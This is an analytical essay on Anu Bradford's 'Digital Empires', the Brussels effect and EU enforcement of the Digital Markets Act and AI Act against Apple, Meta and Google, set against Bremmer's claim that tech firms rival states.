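# Anu Bradford's "Digital Empires" and whether states still govern technology companies

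## What does "Digital Empires" argue about states and companies?

*Digital Empires: The Global Battle to Regulate Technology*, a 2023 book by Columbia Law School professor Anu Bradford, examines the contest over who sets the rules for social media, search engines, online shops, artificial intelligence and the networks they run on. Bradford compares the United States, China and the European Union, which she calls "digital empires" because each spreads its own way of governing technology abroad. Each also struggles with large companies that resist its rules. Bradford argues that governments have the authority to control these companies but may fail to use it. Her position is more guarded than that of readers who often cite the book as evidence that states still have more power than the companies.

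### The view that companies have become powers themselves

The best-known statement of the opposing view is *The Technopolar Moment*, an October 2021 essay in *Foreign Affairs* by Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group. It opens with the claim that states, the main actors in world affairs for nearly 400 years, now have rivals in a handful of technology companies. Axios' *Treating tech giants as nation-states* (2021) reports the essay's central claim, that people should now regard the biggest technology companies as "similar to states". Bremmer wrote that these companies "exercise a form of sovereignty" over digital space, which he described as beyond the reach of regulators. He uses "technopolar" to describe a world order in which such companies are poles of power alongside countries.

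Bremmer saw the latest proof in the weeks after the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, when Facebook and Twitter shut out a sitting president and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network popular with his supporters. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* (2025), Bremmer gives a second example from the war in Ukraine. He writes that Elon Musk's company SpaceX kept Ukraine online in 2022 with its Starlink satellites, but that Musk later refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships, and even the Pentagon could not change his mind.

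In both episodes, private executives made decisions that people normally expect governments to make, but neither company defied a law. Bremmer's examples show companies acting where the law sets no rule, which is a different and more fragile kind of power than being able to ignore a legislature. He partly acknowledged this himself. The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?* quotes his concession that the companies "face constraints on their power to act". Bradford's book bears on how tight those constraints are and who can tighten them.

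### Three models of regulation

In a 2023 essay drawn from the book, Bradford argues that each digital empire has a distinct model of regulation, meaning a way of weighing the market, the state and the individual against one another.

The United States follows the market-driven model, which favours free speech, an open internet and incentives to innovate. It limits government's role, partly on the theory that officials understand technology too poorly to regulate it. The clearest example is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. In *Digital Empires*, an interview with Justin Hendrix (2023) for the website Tech Policy Press, Bradford explained that if someone posts a video on YouTube, Google may take it down or leave it up, and is not liable for what it contains. American products spread the model abroad, an influence Bradford calls "private power". Google, for example, had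 more than 86 percent of the world search market in 2023. The Clinton, Bush and Obama administrations also helped spread the model by urging other governments not to regulate digital technology or censor the internet.

China's state-driven model uses technology to grow the economy, control society and secure the Communist Party's authority. Made in China 2025, a ten-year plan from 2015, is one example. Under the plan, Bradford wrote in *The Battle for the Soul of the Digital Economy* (Groupe d'études géopolitiques, 2023), the government had state-owned enterprises invest in strategic technologies, subsidised domestic firms and encouraged foreign companies to negotiate the transfer of their technology. The model spreads abroad as Chinese firms build mobile networks, data centres and surveillance systems across Asia, Africa and Latin America, often on terms that Western suppliers do not match.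 Bradford cites Pakistan, which chose Huawei for its 5G network without competitive bidding after a Chinese state bank lent it $124.7 million and waived most of the interest. Some buyers dismiss concerns about espionage, as Malaysia's former prime minister Mahathir Mohamad did when he asked, "What is there to spy on in Malaysia?"

The EU's rights-driven model is based on a worry that mirrors the American one: that technology companies do not understand constitutional democracy or their users' rights. The EU regulates to protect fundamental rights, democratic institutions and fair markets. Its best-known law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016, which gives people rights over the data companies hold about them. While the others export products and cables, the EU exports rules through what Bradford calls the Brussels effect, the influence of the European market on companies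 and lawmakers elsewhere.

Bradford's labels describe which way each government leans when its aims conflict, and she does not claim that any government fits its label neatly. The market-driven model "has never existed in a pure form", she told Groupe d'études géopolitiques, and American venture capital helped to build China's technology giants. *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation*, University of Chicago law professor Aziz Huq's 2025 review of her book and two others, lists more of the exceptions she records: Washington subsidises technology firms, and Greece, Hungary and Spain have used spyware against political opponents. Countries outside the three often borrow from several models. India's privacy law, Bradford told Hendrix, follows the GDPR in many respects but adds a tough requirement to keep data inside the country, which resembles China's approach.

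### Horizontal and vertical battles

"Digital Empires" describes horizontal battles, in which governments fight each other over whose rules and values prevail, and vertical battles, in which a government fights the companies it is trying to regulate.

A vertical battle, between a government and companies, can turn into a horizontal one, between governments. European attempts to tax American technology companies, for example, led to talks between governments over a new tax treaty. A horizontal battle can also hold back a vertical one. In the interview with Groupe d'études géopolitiques, Bradford said that Washington hesitates to regulate its own companies for fear of weakening them against Chinese rivals. Huq accepts the tax example but doubts that it generalises. He points out that the fights over chip exports and 5G equipment were between the American and Chinese states from the beginning.

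China is the book's starkest example of a vertical battle, though "battle" may not be the right word. In April 2021 regulators fined the e-commerce company Alibaba a record $2.8 billion under competition law. Bradford notes that Alibaba publicly accepted the penalty "with sincerity" the same day and said it would comply. The fine came early in a campaign that began in late 2020 and later reached financial technology, private education and online games. By contrast, American and European regulators who impose penalties that large can expect years in court. Lola Montero Santos, in *Liberal Democratic Values*, a 2024 review, concludes that there are no vertical battles between China and its own companies, because companies under investigation confess at once and then give money to the government's strategic goals on top of the fine.

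The Alibaba case refutes the strongest version of Bremmer's thesis, that size alone puts a company beyond a state's reach, since Alibaba was on his 2021 list of companies. The case is much less informative about what a democracy can do. Alibaba gave in quickly because China lacks the constraints that slow regulators elsewhere, including courts that might rule against the government. Bradford treats that speed as a problem for democracies, because other governments may find China's way of handling companies attractive.

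The TikTok law shows that a democracy can also coerce a technology company. In April 2024 Congress gave ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, 270 days to sell the video app or face a ban in the United States. TikTok challenged the law, but a federal appeals court upheld it that December, and the Supreme Court did so unanimously on January 17, 2025. Three days later Donald Trump returned to the presidency and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law. He renewed the order several times while his administration arranged a sale. In January 2026 ByteDance gave up control of TikTok's American business to a joint venture whose investors include the software company Oracle, but it kept a stake of just under 20 percent.

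This was a vertical battle that grew out of a horizontal one, since Congress acted because the owner was Chinese. The state won, though a year late because of the president, and ByteDance never showed that it could operate in defiance of the law. But Congress's choice of target limits what the victory proves. Huq observes that many other apps and platforms leak Americans' data to China, some through ordinary commercial deals, and that Congress left nearly all of them alone. He attributes this to the strength of the domestic technology industry, whose profits a general privacy law would cut. The United States forced a foreign company to sell, but it has done nothing comparable to Google or Meta, the companies most people have in mind when they ask whether states still govern.

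### Corporate freedom as a political choice

Bradford argues that the American state gave technology companies their freedom. Congress passed Section 230, and the government kept privacy protections weak and antitrust law lenient, then promoted the same approach abroad. The defence industry had already supplied early funding for the technology sector, as she reminded Hendrix. On this account, the companies grew large because legislation allowed it, not because they seized a new territory from the state, as the technopolar thesis claims.

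A legislature can therefore take the permissions back. Bradford said in the same interview that American lawmakers still have the power to rewrite the laws that set the companies free. This separates her from Bremmer, because she sees something closer to a licence than to the transfer of sovereignty he describes.

She then argues that governments have started to revoke it. She told Groupe d'études géopolitiques that Apple, Amazon, Google and Meta faced more than seventy antitrust investigations worldwide in the summer of 2021, over fifty of them opened within the previous two years. Bradford lists Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and South Korea among the countries moving from the market-driven model towards European-style rules. In the United States, the federal government sued Google and Meta, and 72 percent of adults in a 2020 survey said social media companies had too much power and influence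 in politics.

This last part of the argument is the weakest. Investigations, lawsuits and opinion polls are evidence that governments want control, but they may never get it. By Bradford's own account, for example, lobbying, political deadlock and the rivalry with China have kept Congress from passing laws that much of the public supports. If companies can persuade a legislature to leave its powers unused for decades, those powers begin to look like a formality. A defender of the technopolar thesis could argue this while accepting all of Bradford's history. Bremmer came close to doing so in 2025, when he wrote that governments had tried to take back power, through the EU's new platform laws and other measures, but had not changed who writes the rules of the digital world.

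Bradford acknowledges that her conclusion is conditional. In December 2023 she told Groupe d'études géopolitiques that the European model's victory could appear "hollow" if the market-driven model prevails in practice and the companies "remain ungoverned". The EU might win its horizontal battle with other governments, which would copy its laws, but lose its vertical battle with the companies, which would carry on as before. She has often called Europe's enforcement record poor. She also told Hendrix that liberal democracy could lose to either China or the technology companies. In either case, she said, the world would have to concede that only authoritarians or companies can govern the digital economy, and that "those are the real digital empires".

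If the condition fails, Bradford reaches the same conclusion as Bremmer, so the book does not refute him. But she denies that the outcome is already settled or that technology determines it.

### Objections to the three models

Several reviewers question Bradford's count of three empires. Huq complains that she either ignores smaller powers or treats their laws as by-products of great-power rivalry, and cites the African Union's Malabo Convention, a cybersecurity and personal data agreement that differs from EU law on most points. In *Who's Rulin' Who?*, Julie Cohen (2024) proposes India as a fourth empire. India turned down Facebook's offer of a free but restricted internet service in 2016, has banned more than 300 Chinese apps, and has built its own public system for digital identity and payments, which international bodies now promote to other countries.

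Bradford answered the argument about India before Cohen made it. An empire in her sense has to expand, and in 2023 she told Hendrix that she did not see Indian companies, technology or regulation spreading beyond India. That was a fair reply at the time, though it weakens with every country that adopts the Indian system. The dispute matters less to the question of states and companies, because India banned foreign apps and rejected Facebook's terms. Counting India as an empire would therefore give Bradford another example of a government that can refuse technology companies.

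Bradford explains governments' conduct chiefly by their ideas: Americans believe in markets, Europeans in rights, and the Chinese leadership in the state. Huq thinks interests explain more, which is a harder objection. He argues that the American government has never stayed out of the technology market. Military spending gave rise to Silicon Valley, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside about $39 billion to bring semiconductor manufacturing home, and the National Security Agency buys Americans' browsing records from commercial data brokers. In Europe, the treaties of the 1950s dealt with economic integration and did not address individual rights. Huq finds the Chinese model the most convincing of the three, but he cites research that China's privacy law responds to public anger over the abuse of data, much as a democratic government's might.

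Huq would replace the models with a description of who holds power in each place. In the United States, officials and technology executives partly belong to the same elite. The companies depend on public money, and the state depends on the companies for surveillance and for influence abroad. In China, firms obey the party. On this account, it is hard to say whether the American state governs technology companies, because the two are hard to separate. Bremmer took a similar view in 2025, describing a "fusion" of state and technological power in Washington and calling the contest between governments and Big Tech the wrong question.

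Cohen argues that Bradford treats the state as fixed and acting on technology from outside, while technology has been changing how governing works. No court can review every request to remove a post or every dispute with an online seller. Companies decide most of these themselves, and regulators increasingly oversee the companies through audits and compliance reports that the companies help to produce. A company may therefore comply with a law and still make most of the daily decisions itself.

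Huq himself sets out Bradford's best defence of her models. She claims only that they describe central tendencies, so a list of exceptions does not refute them, and a critic needs a better model before discarding hers. But he also recognises that a claim about tendencies is difficult to test if it survives every counterexample.

Bradford has a stronger reply on the narrower question of states and companies, because her argument there does not depend on the models being right. If Congress gave the companies their freedom, it can take that freedom away, whether it acted out of faith in markets or to build up national champions. Huq's evidence even helps her, because a state that financed the industry, buys its data and controls its exports is far from having lost digital space to a rival sovereign. But his account weakens her forecast. A government that relies on its companies for intelligence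 and for an edge over China has good reasons to leave them alone, and public anger may not outweigh those reasons.

By the same reasoning, a government is most likely to act in the EU. The EU has few large technology companies of its own, so strict rules meet little opposition there. Huq takes a cynical view of this and calls the EU a "regulatory simulacra state", one that can easily pass demanding laws because it lacks the means to enforce them and leaves enforcement to national authorities. This description fits the GDPR well, but it fits the Digital Markets Act of 2022 less well because the European Commission itself enforces that law on the largest platforms.

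## How can EU rules bind companies based elsewhere?

EU law binds a foreign company once it does business in Europe. The GDPR, for instance, covers any organisation that offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors them there, wherever it has its headquarters. Most countries likewise expect foreign firms to obey local law. In *The Brussels Effect*, an article she expanded into a book in 2020, Bradford (2012) set out to explain why companies often also apply the European rule to customers on other continents, where European officials have no authority.

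Bradford distinguishes two forms of the Brussels effect. In the de facto form, a company chooses to follow the EU rule worldwide because one standard suits it better than several. In the de jure form, another government writes a similar rule into its own law. She originally linked the two through lobbying, since an exporter that has already paid to meet the EU standard wants its own government to impose the same cost on rivals at home. In *The European Union in a globalised world*, an interview about the book, Bradford (2021) added that EU laws are detailed and available in many languages, so a government with few experts can copy one more easily than it can draft its own.

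### The five conditions

*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), a shorter version of the original article, sets out five conditions that must all hold for the de facto effect to occur.

The regulating power needs a large market. A company adapts to a foreign rule when access to the market is worth more than the cost of adapting, and few exporters could replace the EU's roughly 500 million consumers. But this incentive varies by industry. American carmakers sold almost no cars in Europe, so an EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in vehicles barely affected them, while Japanese and Korean manufacturers with large European sales adapted.

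It also needs regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise, resources and legal powers to write workable rules and punish companies that break them. The EU has plenty of this in competition policy and much less in corporate taxation, where the member states have kept their powers.

The EU's standards must be strict. A company that meets the strictest rule can usually sell in countries with laxer ones, so companies follow the strictest rule. The United States had the strictest consumer and environmental protections until the 1980s, when Europe began to overtake it.

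The target of the rule must not be able to move away easily, a condition Bradford calls inelasticity. Capital is mobile, so a European tax on financial transactions could drive trading to other centres. Consumers mostly stay where they are, so a company must either sell them a compliant product or give up their business.

The last condition is non-divisibility, meaning that the company cannot split its product or conduct by region, or would find it too costly. The obstacle can be legal. In 2001 the European Commission blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, which American authorities had cleared. This ended the deal worldwide, because two companies cannot merge in only some countries. The obstacle can also be technical, as when Google struggled to isolate the data it collected in Europe, or economic, as when Dow Chemical made all its production comply with EU chemicals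 law. Some companies also do not want to tell customers elsewhere that Europeans get better treatment.

When a company can cheaply treat Europe separately from its other markets, it can comply with EU rules only in Europe. Film distributors sold DVDs with regional codes, and multinationals follow European rules on working hours only for their European staff. Bradford warned that technology companies might learn to divide their products too. This matters a great deal for software, because a company can often detect where a user is and change what that user sees.

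### A worked example

In this invented example, an AI company earns $600 million a year in the EU before a new rule takes effect. Complying with the rule costs $150 million, plus either $100 million to apply it to customers worldwide or $300 million to build and maintain a separate EU version. The table shows the cost of each choice in millions of dollars, counting lost profit as the cost of leaving the EU.

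| Situation | Comply worldwide | Comply only in the EU | Leave the EU | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 250 | 450 | 600 | Comply worldwide |
| Separate version adds only 20 | 250 | 170 | 600 | Comply only in the EU |
| EU profit is only 100 | 250 | 450 | 100 | Leave |

Market size affects whether a company stays in Europe, while divisibility affects whether it applies the EU rule worldwide. The company stays if its profit in Europe exceeds the cost of complying there plus the cost of either running a separate version or applying the rule worldwide, whichever is cheaper. It applies the rule worldwide only if doing so costs less than running a separate version. A bigger European market would therefore keep more companies in Europe, but would not by itself make them more likely to apply the rule elsewhere.

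The company could also break the law. If it expected to pay only $50 million in fines, that would be cheaper than any option in the table. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) make the same point without figures in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that a company that can ignore a rule inside the EU has no compliant product to offer elsewhere. Poor enforcement therefore weakens EU law abroad as well as at home.

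### What companies extended after the GDPR

The GDPR began to apply on May 25, 2018, and gave companies a choice much like the one in the example. Microsoft (2018) announced that it would extend the rights "at the heart of GDPR" to all its consumer customers. These rights let customers find out what data the company held about them, correct it, delete it or take it elsewhere. Apple first let Europeans download their personal data through a web page, then extended this to Americans later that year.

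Google revised its privacy policy for users everywhere, but it did not give them every right that people in the EU have. People in the EU can ask a search engine to remove links to outdated or irrelevant information about them, a right the EU's Court of Justice recognised before the GDPR included it. Google resisted applying these removals worldwide, and in 2019 the same court ruled that EU law did not require it to.

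Facebook, now Meta, offered much of its new privacy system to users everywhere. Egan and Beringer (2018), both Facebook executives, wrote in *Complying With New Privacy Laws and Offering New Privacy Protections to Everyone* that all users would review their choices on targeted advertising and sensitive profile information. Tools to see, download and delete data, designed with the GDPR in mind, would also be available globally. Some protections applied only in Europe. In certain EU countries, users aged 13 to 15 needed a parent's permission for some features, while teenagers elsewhere would only be asked for their own preferences.

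Facebook also changed which company its users had a contract with. Until then, everyone outside the United States and Canada had agreed terms with its Irish subsidiary. Facebook would keep this arrangement only for Europeans, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal's *Facebook to Restrict Number of Users Protected Under EU’s New Privacy Law* (2018), which removed 1.5 billion people in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from the GDPR's reach. Facebook responded, "We apply the same privacy protections everywhere", as quoted in TechRadar's *Facebook will move the data of 1.5 billion users*. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, made a similar change and assurance that month, according to the Reuters passage in Boing Boing's *Schroedinger's Zuck* (2018).

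Facebook's assurance and the change of contract are compatible, because a user in Brazil could have the same privacy settings as a user in France but lose the protection of European law. Associated Press' *Microsoft pledges to extend EU data rights worldwide* (2018) reported that Facebook offered the same controls worldwide but did not promise European-style rights. Under the de facto effect, a company often changes its product outside Europe too, but decides how long the change lasts there. Siegmann and Anderljung give a later example from WhatsApp, which Meta owns. In 2021, WhatsApp applied some of the most criticised parts of a new privacy policy only to users outside Europe.

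For a wider measure, Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 Princeton thesis, which found that 58 percent of popular websites offered American users the right both to delete their data and to transfer it. That is substantial, though incomplete, reach for a law that does not directly govern Americans' dealings with American websites.

European privacy law also spread through foreign legislatures. By 2021, 145 countries had comprehensive data privacy laws. In 2012, the legal scholar Graham Greenleaf examined 33 non-European laws for ten features that appeared in the EU's 1995 data directive but not in older international agreements. He found at least seven of the ten in 19 of the laws. These shared features are better evidence of borrowing than a general resemblance, because countries are less likely to arrive at them independently.

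Some of that borrowing was a response to pressure. The GDPR lets personal data flow freely to a country only if the Commission judges its protection adequate, and Japan strengthened its privacy rules before it obtained such a decision. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from a Washington think tank, describes the whole Brussels effect as coercion and "regulatory imperialism". Bradford had rejected that charge in *Exporting Standards*, arguing that the effect was largely a by-product of building a single European market. ITIF has a point about data transfers, since the Commission decides which countries qualify, but its description does not fit Microsoft's decision to give Americans rights that no European official had demanded.

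### Changes that stop at the EU's border

Apple has applied some European rules worldwide and others only in the EU, depending on how easily it could split the product. The EU required phones to have USB-C charging ports from the end of 2024, and Apple switched worldwide with the iPhone 15 in 2023. Making one phone for Europe and another for everyone else would have been expensive. But when the Digital Markets Act obliged Apple to allow rival app stores, it made the change in March 2024 only for users in the EU. The phones were the same, and Apple could use software to identify which users qualified.

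Siegmann and Anderljung had expected this, writing in 2022 that much of the Digital Markets Act would probably have little de facto effect outside the EU, because companies could vary their behavior by region at little cost and had a lot to gain from the practices the law would forbid. Apple earns commissions from its own store, so opening the iPhone everywhere would have cost it far more than writing some extra software. Rival app stores did reach iPhones in Japan in December 2025, but only because Japan's own law on smartphone competition took effect.

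Companies have also withheld products from Europe. In June 2024 Apple said it would delay its Apple Intelligence features in the EU, citing the Digital Markets Act. They did not reach European iPhones until the following spring. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its new multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. When it released Llama 4, a family of such models, in April 2025, the licence excluded companies based in the EU.

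These decisions resemble the choice to leave in the worked example, but on a much smaller scale. Apple could withhold a feature without giving up its European iPhone sales. A large market therefore protects the EU less well than Bradford's theory implies, because a company can pull out of it one product at a time. Withholding a product still hurts the company somewhat, and Apple did eventually bring its AI features to Europe. But while a feature is withheld, European customers have a reason to blame the regulator.

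The Centre for European Reform's *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets* argues that the EU's underlying advantages remain largely intact, but that lawmakers may grow so confident in the Brussels effect that they neglect to write good laws. Poor drafting may explain some delays, but better drafting would not have made Apple want to allow rival app stores in the United States.

### The 2022 forecast for the AI Act

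Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022, when the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was still a proposal. They revised Bradford's five conditions and turned them into a decision tree. They asked in turn whether EU law would be stricter than other countries' laws, whether companies would stay in Europe, and whether those that stayed would apply the rules elsewhere. They examined the proposal's requirements and types of AI system separately, and compared them with EU laws on data protection, product liability and product safety.

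Much of their analysis relies on what they call early forking, changing a basic part of a system early in its development. If a rule affects the data or training behind a model, a company that doesn't want to apply the rule everywhere may have to maintain two models. If the rule only requires a notice that the user is talking to a chatbot, the company can show the notice only to Europeans.

The authors therefore expected EU rules to spread most through high-risk AI systems, those whose errors can seriously harm people, when sold by multinational companies. They thought a de facto effect was likely for medical devices and plausible for software that hires or manages workers. They considered it unlikely for credit scoring and most government uses, where suppliers tend to be national or regional. They predicted an effect for some general-purpose AI models if the final law covered them and compliance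 required changing the underlying model. They also expected that a developer could avoid the requirements by forbidding customers to use its model for high-risk purposes, as OpenAI already did for decisions on credit and employment.

Their central prediction, about high-risk systems, is still untested because the EU postponed the relevant duties before they took effect. The evidence on general-purpose models is mixed. The final Act covered them, and in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed a voluntary European code on how to comply, though Meta refused. The companies that signed publish safety policies that apply to their models in every market, as the forecast suggests. But OpenAI and Anthropic adopted their first such policies in 2023, before the Act was final, so European law cannot be the only cause.

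The forecast is also hard to score. Its authors mostly used words such as "likely" and "plausibly", which leave room for many outcomes.

### AI laws outside Europe

Siegmann and Anderljung expected the EU's main trading partners to adopt similar rules most readily (the de jure effect), and thought China more likely to do so than the United States. They doubted that company lobbying would be the main way EU rules spread to other governments. Bradford emphasizes lobbying, but they found only one clear case of it spreading an EU rule, a scheme for environmental audits in the 1990s. They expected governments to treat the AI Act as a model, especially its requirements for high-risk systems, even if countries such as Britain and Brazil regulated AI sector by sector.

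South Korea and Brazil have moved closer to the EU's approach to AI law. South Korea passed a general AI law in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. It places extra duties on "high-impact" systems in areas such as health care and hiring but, unlike the EU's law, bans no uses outright. Brazil's Senate also approved a general bill in December 2024. Like the EU's law, the bill sorts systems by risk and prohibits some, but it would also require companies to pay copyright owners whose work they use to train AI. The bill remained in the Chamber of Deputies throughout 2025.

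The authors expected any EU influence in the United States to come through the states. In 2024, Colorado passed a law that Huq describes as similar in regulatory style to the AI Act, because it sorts systems by the harm they could do and sets duties in advance. But Colorado's legislature postponed the law in 2025 before it took effect, Virginia's governor vetoed a comparable bill that March, and Texas removed most of the European-style duties from its own bill before passing it.

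California took a narrower approach in September 2025, requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Siegmann and Anderljung had predicted that once states adopted strict rules, many companies would ask Congress for similar national rules. In 2025 OpenAI and other companies instead asked the federal government to override state AI laws, but the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on such laws by 99 votes to 1.

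Huq argues that similarities between these laws do not prove European power. Governments facing the same technology may adopt the same solutions, he writes, and their convergence "reflects no meaningful European hegemony". He also expects rivalry between the US and China to limit any agreement to less important questions. Siegmann and Anderljung partly agree with him, noting that it is hard to distinguish EU influence from a common response to the same need.

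Greenleaf's method suggests distinguishing borrowing from independent invention by looking for distinctive details that a legislature would be unlikely to devise on its own. Colorado's law passes that test fairly well, since it borrows the EU's category of "high-risk" systems and its term "deployer" for an organisation that uses one. California's law is a weaker case because its safety frameworks resemble those leading companies were already publishing.

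Huq's objection does more to weaken the claim that Europe governs the world than the claim that states can govern companies. South Korea's law binds Google in South Korea whether or not its drafters copied EU law. Yet even a country that copies EU law faithfully may lack the regulatory capacity that Bradford's theory requires. The maximum fine under the South Korean law is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is too little to influence a company of Google's size.

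## Have the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act changed what companies do?

The EU can impose far larger fines than South Korea. Under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or 20 percent for a repeated breach. The AI Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose AI models at 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The largest platforms have had to obey the DMA since March 2024, and several have changed their products in Europe because of it. The Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, and has so far mostly asked companies for information.

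### What a gatekeeper must do

The DMA covers services that businesses need to reach their customers, such as search engines, app stores and social networks. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it offers the same service in at least three member states and has had either an EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. The service must also have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three years. A company can contest the presumption, and the Commission can investigate and designate a company that misses these thresholds.

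In September 2023 the Commission designated Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act. ByteDance challenged its designation and lost in the General Court, the EU's lower court, in July 2024.

Under ordinary competition law, the Commission must prove that a company dominates a market and has abused its position, which can take a very long time. For example, the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld a fine of about €4.1 billion in *Google Android* (2026) on July 2, 2026, in a case the Commission had decided in 2018. The DMA instead lists duties in advance, and they bind every gatekeeper without proof of harm.

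Three of those duties led to the fines on Apple, Meta and Google. A gatekeeper must let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere and send them there to buy, a practice known as steering. It must get users' consent before combining their personal data across services, and offer those who refuse an equivalent service that uses less data. It must not rank its own services above similar ones from other companies.

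### How Apple and Meta responded to their fines

The Commission issued its first DMA fines in April 2025, including €500 million against Apple for restricting how App Store developers could steer customers to offers elsewhere. In June, as a 60-day deadline expired, Apple changed its EU terms so that developers could promote offers on websites and in other app stores. It also introduced new fees, so it still receives a share of the resulting sales. Apple appealed to the General Court in July, arguing that the Commission had gone beyond what the law required.

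The Commission fined Meta €200 million over the choice it had given Facebook and Instagram users since November 2023, which was to let it combine their data for personalised advertising or pay a monthly subscription. The Commission objected that Meta offered no equivalent option to people who wanted to share less data. Meta added a free version with less personalised advertising in November 2024, and the fine covered only the months before that. The Commission was still not satisfied, and in December 2025 it announced that Meta would offer Europeans a clearer choice from January 2026. Meta appealed against the fine.

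So the Commission changed what Apple and Meta did, as well as fining them, but each company kept much of what it had been defending. Apple still collects fees on sales outside its store, and Meta still uses some personal data to show advertising to users who choose to share less. The law forbids neither practice outright, which leaves plenty of room to negotiate how much of each is allowed.

### The €890 million fine on Google

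On July 23, 2026, Google became the third company fined under the DMA. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) announces two decisions. Google must pay €460 million for giving its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results more prominence than rivals' results, and €430 million for restricting how developers in its Play app store direct customers to offers elsewhere. The Commission accepted that Google could charge developers for bringing them a new customer, but found that its fees were too high and lasted too long. The second decision is therefore also relevant to Apple's new fees.

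The fine, which Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026) put at $1.02 billion, is less than one day of revenue for Google's parent company, Alphabet, which took in more than $400 billion in 2025, or about $1.1 billion a day. The threat of further penalties is more serious. Xinhua reports that if Google fails to comply within 60 days, the Commission may fine it up to 5 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay. At the maximum rate, these penalties would be roughly $55 million a day and would exceed the original fine in under three weeks.

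Before the decision, Google had already rolled out new steering terms and was testing new ways to display shopping, hotel and flight results, which the Commission called "substantial progress". The Straits Times' *Google hit with $1.3 billion EU fine* (2026), which gives the sum in Singapore dollars, reported that Google would probably avoid further fines because of this progress. Google told Android Authority that its search changes had sharply reduced travel bookings and cost the affected countries tourism revenue (Rao, 2026, *Google is facing a $1 billion fine*). It also warned that the Play Store rules could expose users to unsafe apps.

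The Commission opened both investigations in March 2024, less than three weeks after the duties began to apply, and took 28 months to decide. That was much faster than the Android case, but Google kept the advantages of the old design for most of that time. McNeil (2026), in *EU strikes Google with $1 billion fine in major crackdown*, reported that the Commission went ahead while President Trump was threatening retaliation.

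### Opening Android and search data to AI rivals

A week earlier, on July 16, the Commission had adopted two orders that affect AI more directly, ahead of the July 27 deadline given on its consultation page. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) describes them as binding instructions on how to carry out existing duties. The Commission cannot impose a fine under this procedure, but it can fine Google later for disobeying the instructions.

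The first order concerns Android, which runs on the phones of about 60 percent of mobile users in the EU. Google's assistant Gemini can wake when a user speaks to it, read what is on the screen and carry out tasks in other apps, while rival assistants mostly cannot. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page on AI services lists 11 Android features that Google must open to rivals free of charge, including on phones made by other companies. Users could then ask a different assistant to order groceries or find a flight number in their email. Google must do most of this by August 1, 2027, but has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

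Google won some concessions in the final order. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis that counts the features slightly differently, compares the order with the April draft. The final order lets Google restrict five features to assistants that pass a certification programme, which Google will administer. The Commission had ruled out that kind of discretion in the draft, and has tried to limit the risk by requiring objective criteria, independent certifiers and a decision within four weeks. Some control is reasonable because an assistant that can operate a user's apps could do serious damage, but Google will help decide which of its competitors are safe enough.

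The second order requires Google to share data on what people search for and which results they click. Google had offered such data before, but according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page on search data, Google removed between 90 and 100 percent of unique queries and excluded AI chatbots. No rival made meaningful use of the offer, and two years of talks did not fix the terms.

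From January 2027, Google must share the data with established search engines and well-funded newcomers, including chatbots that search the web. The price must reflect the extra cost of sharing plus a reasonable return. Recipients may use the data to improve their search services, but not to train general-purpose AI models.

Before sharing anything, Google must remove names and account details, drop queries that contain rare terms, and place each user in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. Independent auditors must also check each recipient's safeguards. These privacy rules will remove some of the data that would most help a small search engine compete, because unusual queries are the ones it sees least often.

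Google challenged both orders in September 2026 (Tuoi Tre News, *Google challenges EU orders to open up to AI, search-engine rivals*, 2026). It argues that Android is already open to other services and that the search order lacks adequate safeguards and user consent (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026). In *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026), The News International reports that Google also asked the General Court to suspend the search order while the case continues, citing in a statement a risk of "serious harm to the privacy of European users".

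These orders go further than the fines, because officials are specifying how parts of Google's products must work before the market for AI assistants has settled. They also test whether the DMA can keep up with AI. The law has no separate category for chatbots, so the Commission has to reach them through search engines, operating systems and other services it already regulates. It is still discussing with Google how the ban on a company favouring its own services applies to AI Overviews and AI Mode, which put AI-written answers in search results.

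### Whether users and rivals are better off

Some smaller companies gained quickly. When Apple began asking European iPhone users to choose a browser in March 2024, Aloha Browser, a small Cypriot company, reported that its EU users rose by 250 percent that month. That August, Epic Games brought Fortnite back to European iPhones through its own app store, four years after Apple had removed the game. But a large percentage gain by a small company has little effect on one of Apple's size, and rival app stores have struggled. MacPaw, a Ukrainian software company, closed its Setapp Mobile store in February 2026 and blamed Apple's complex and changing business terms.

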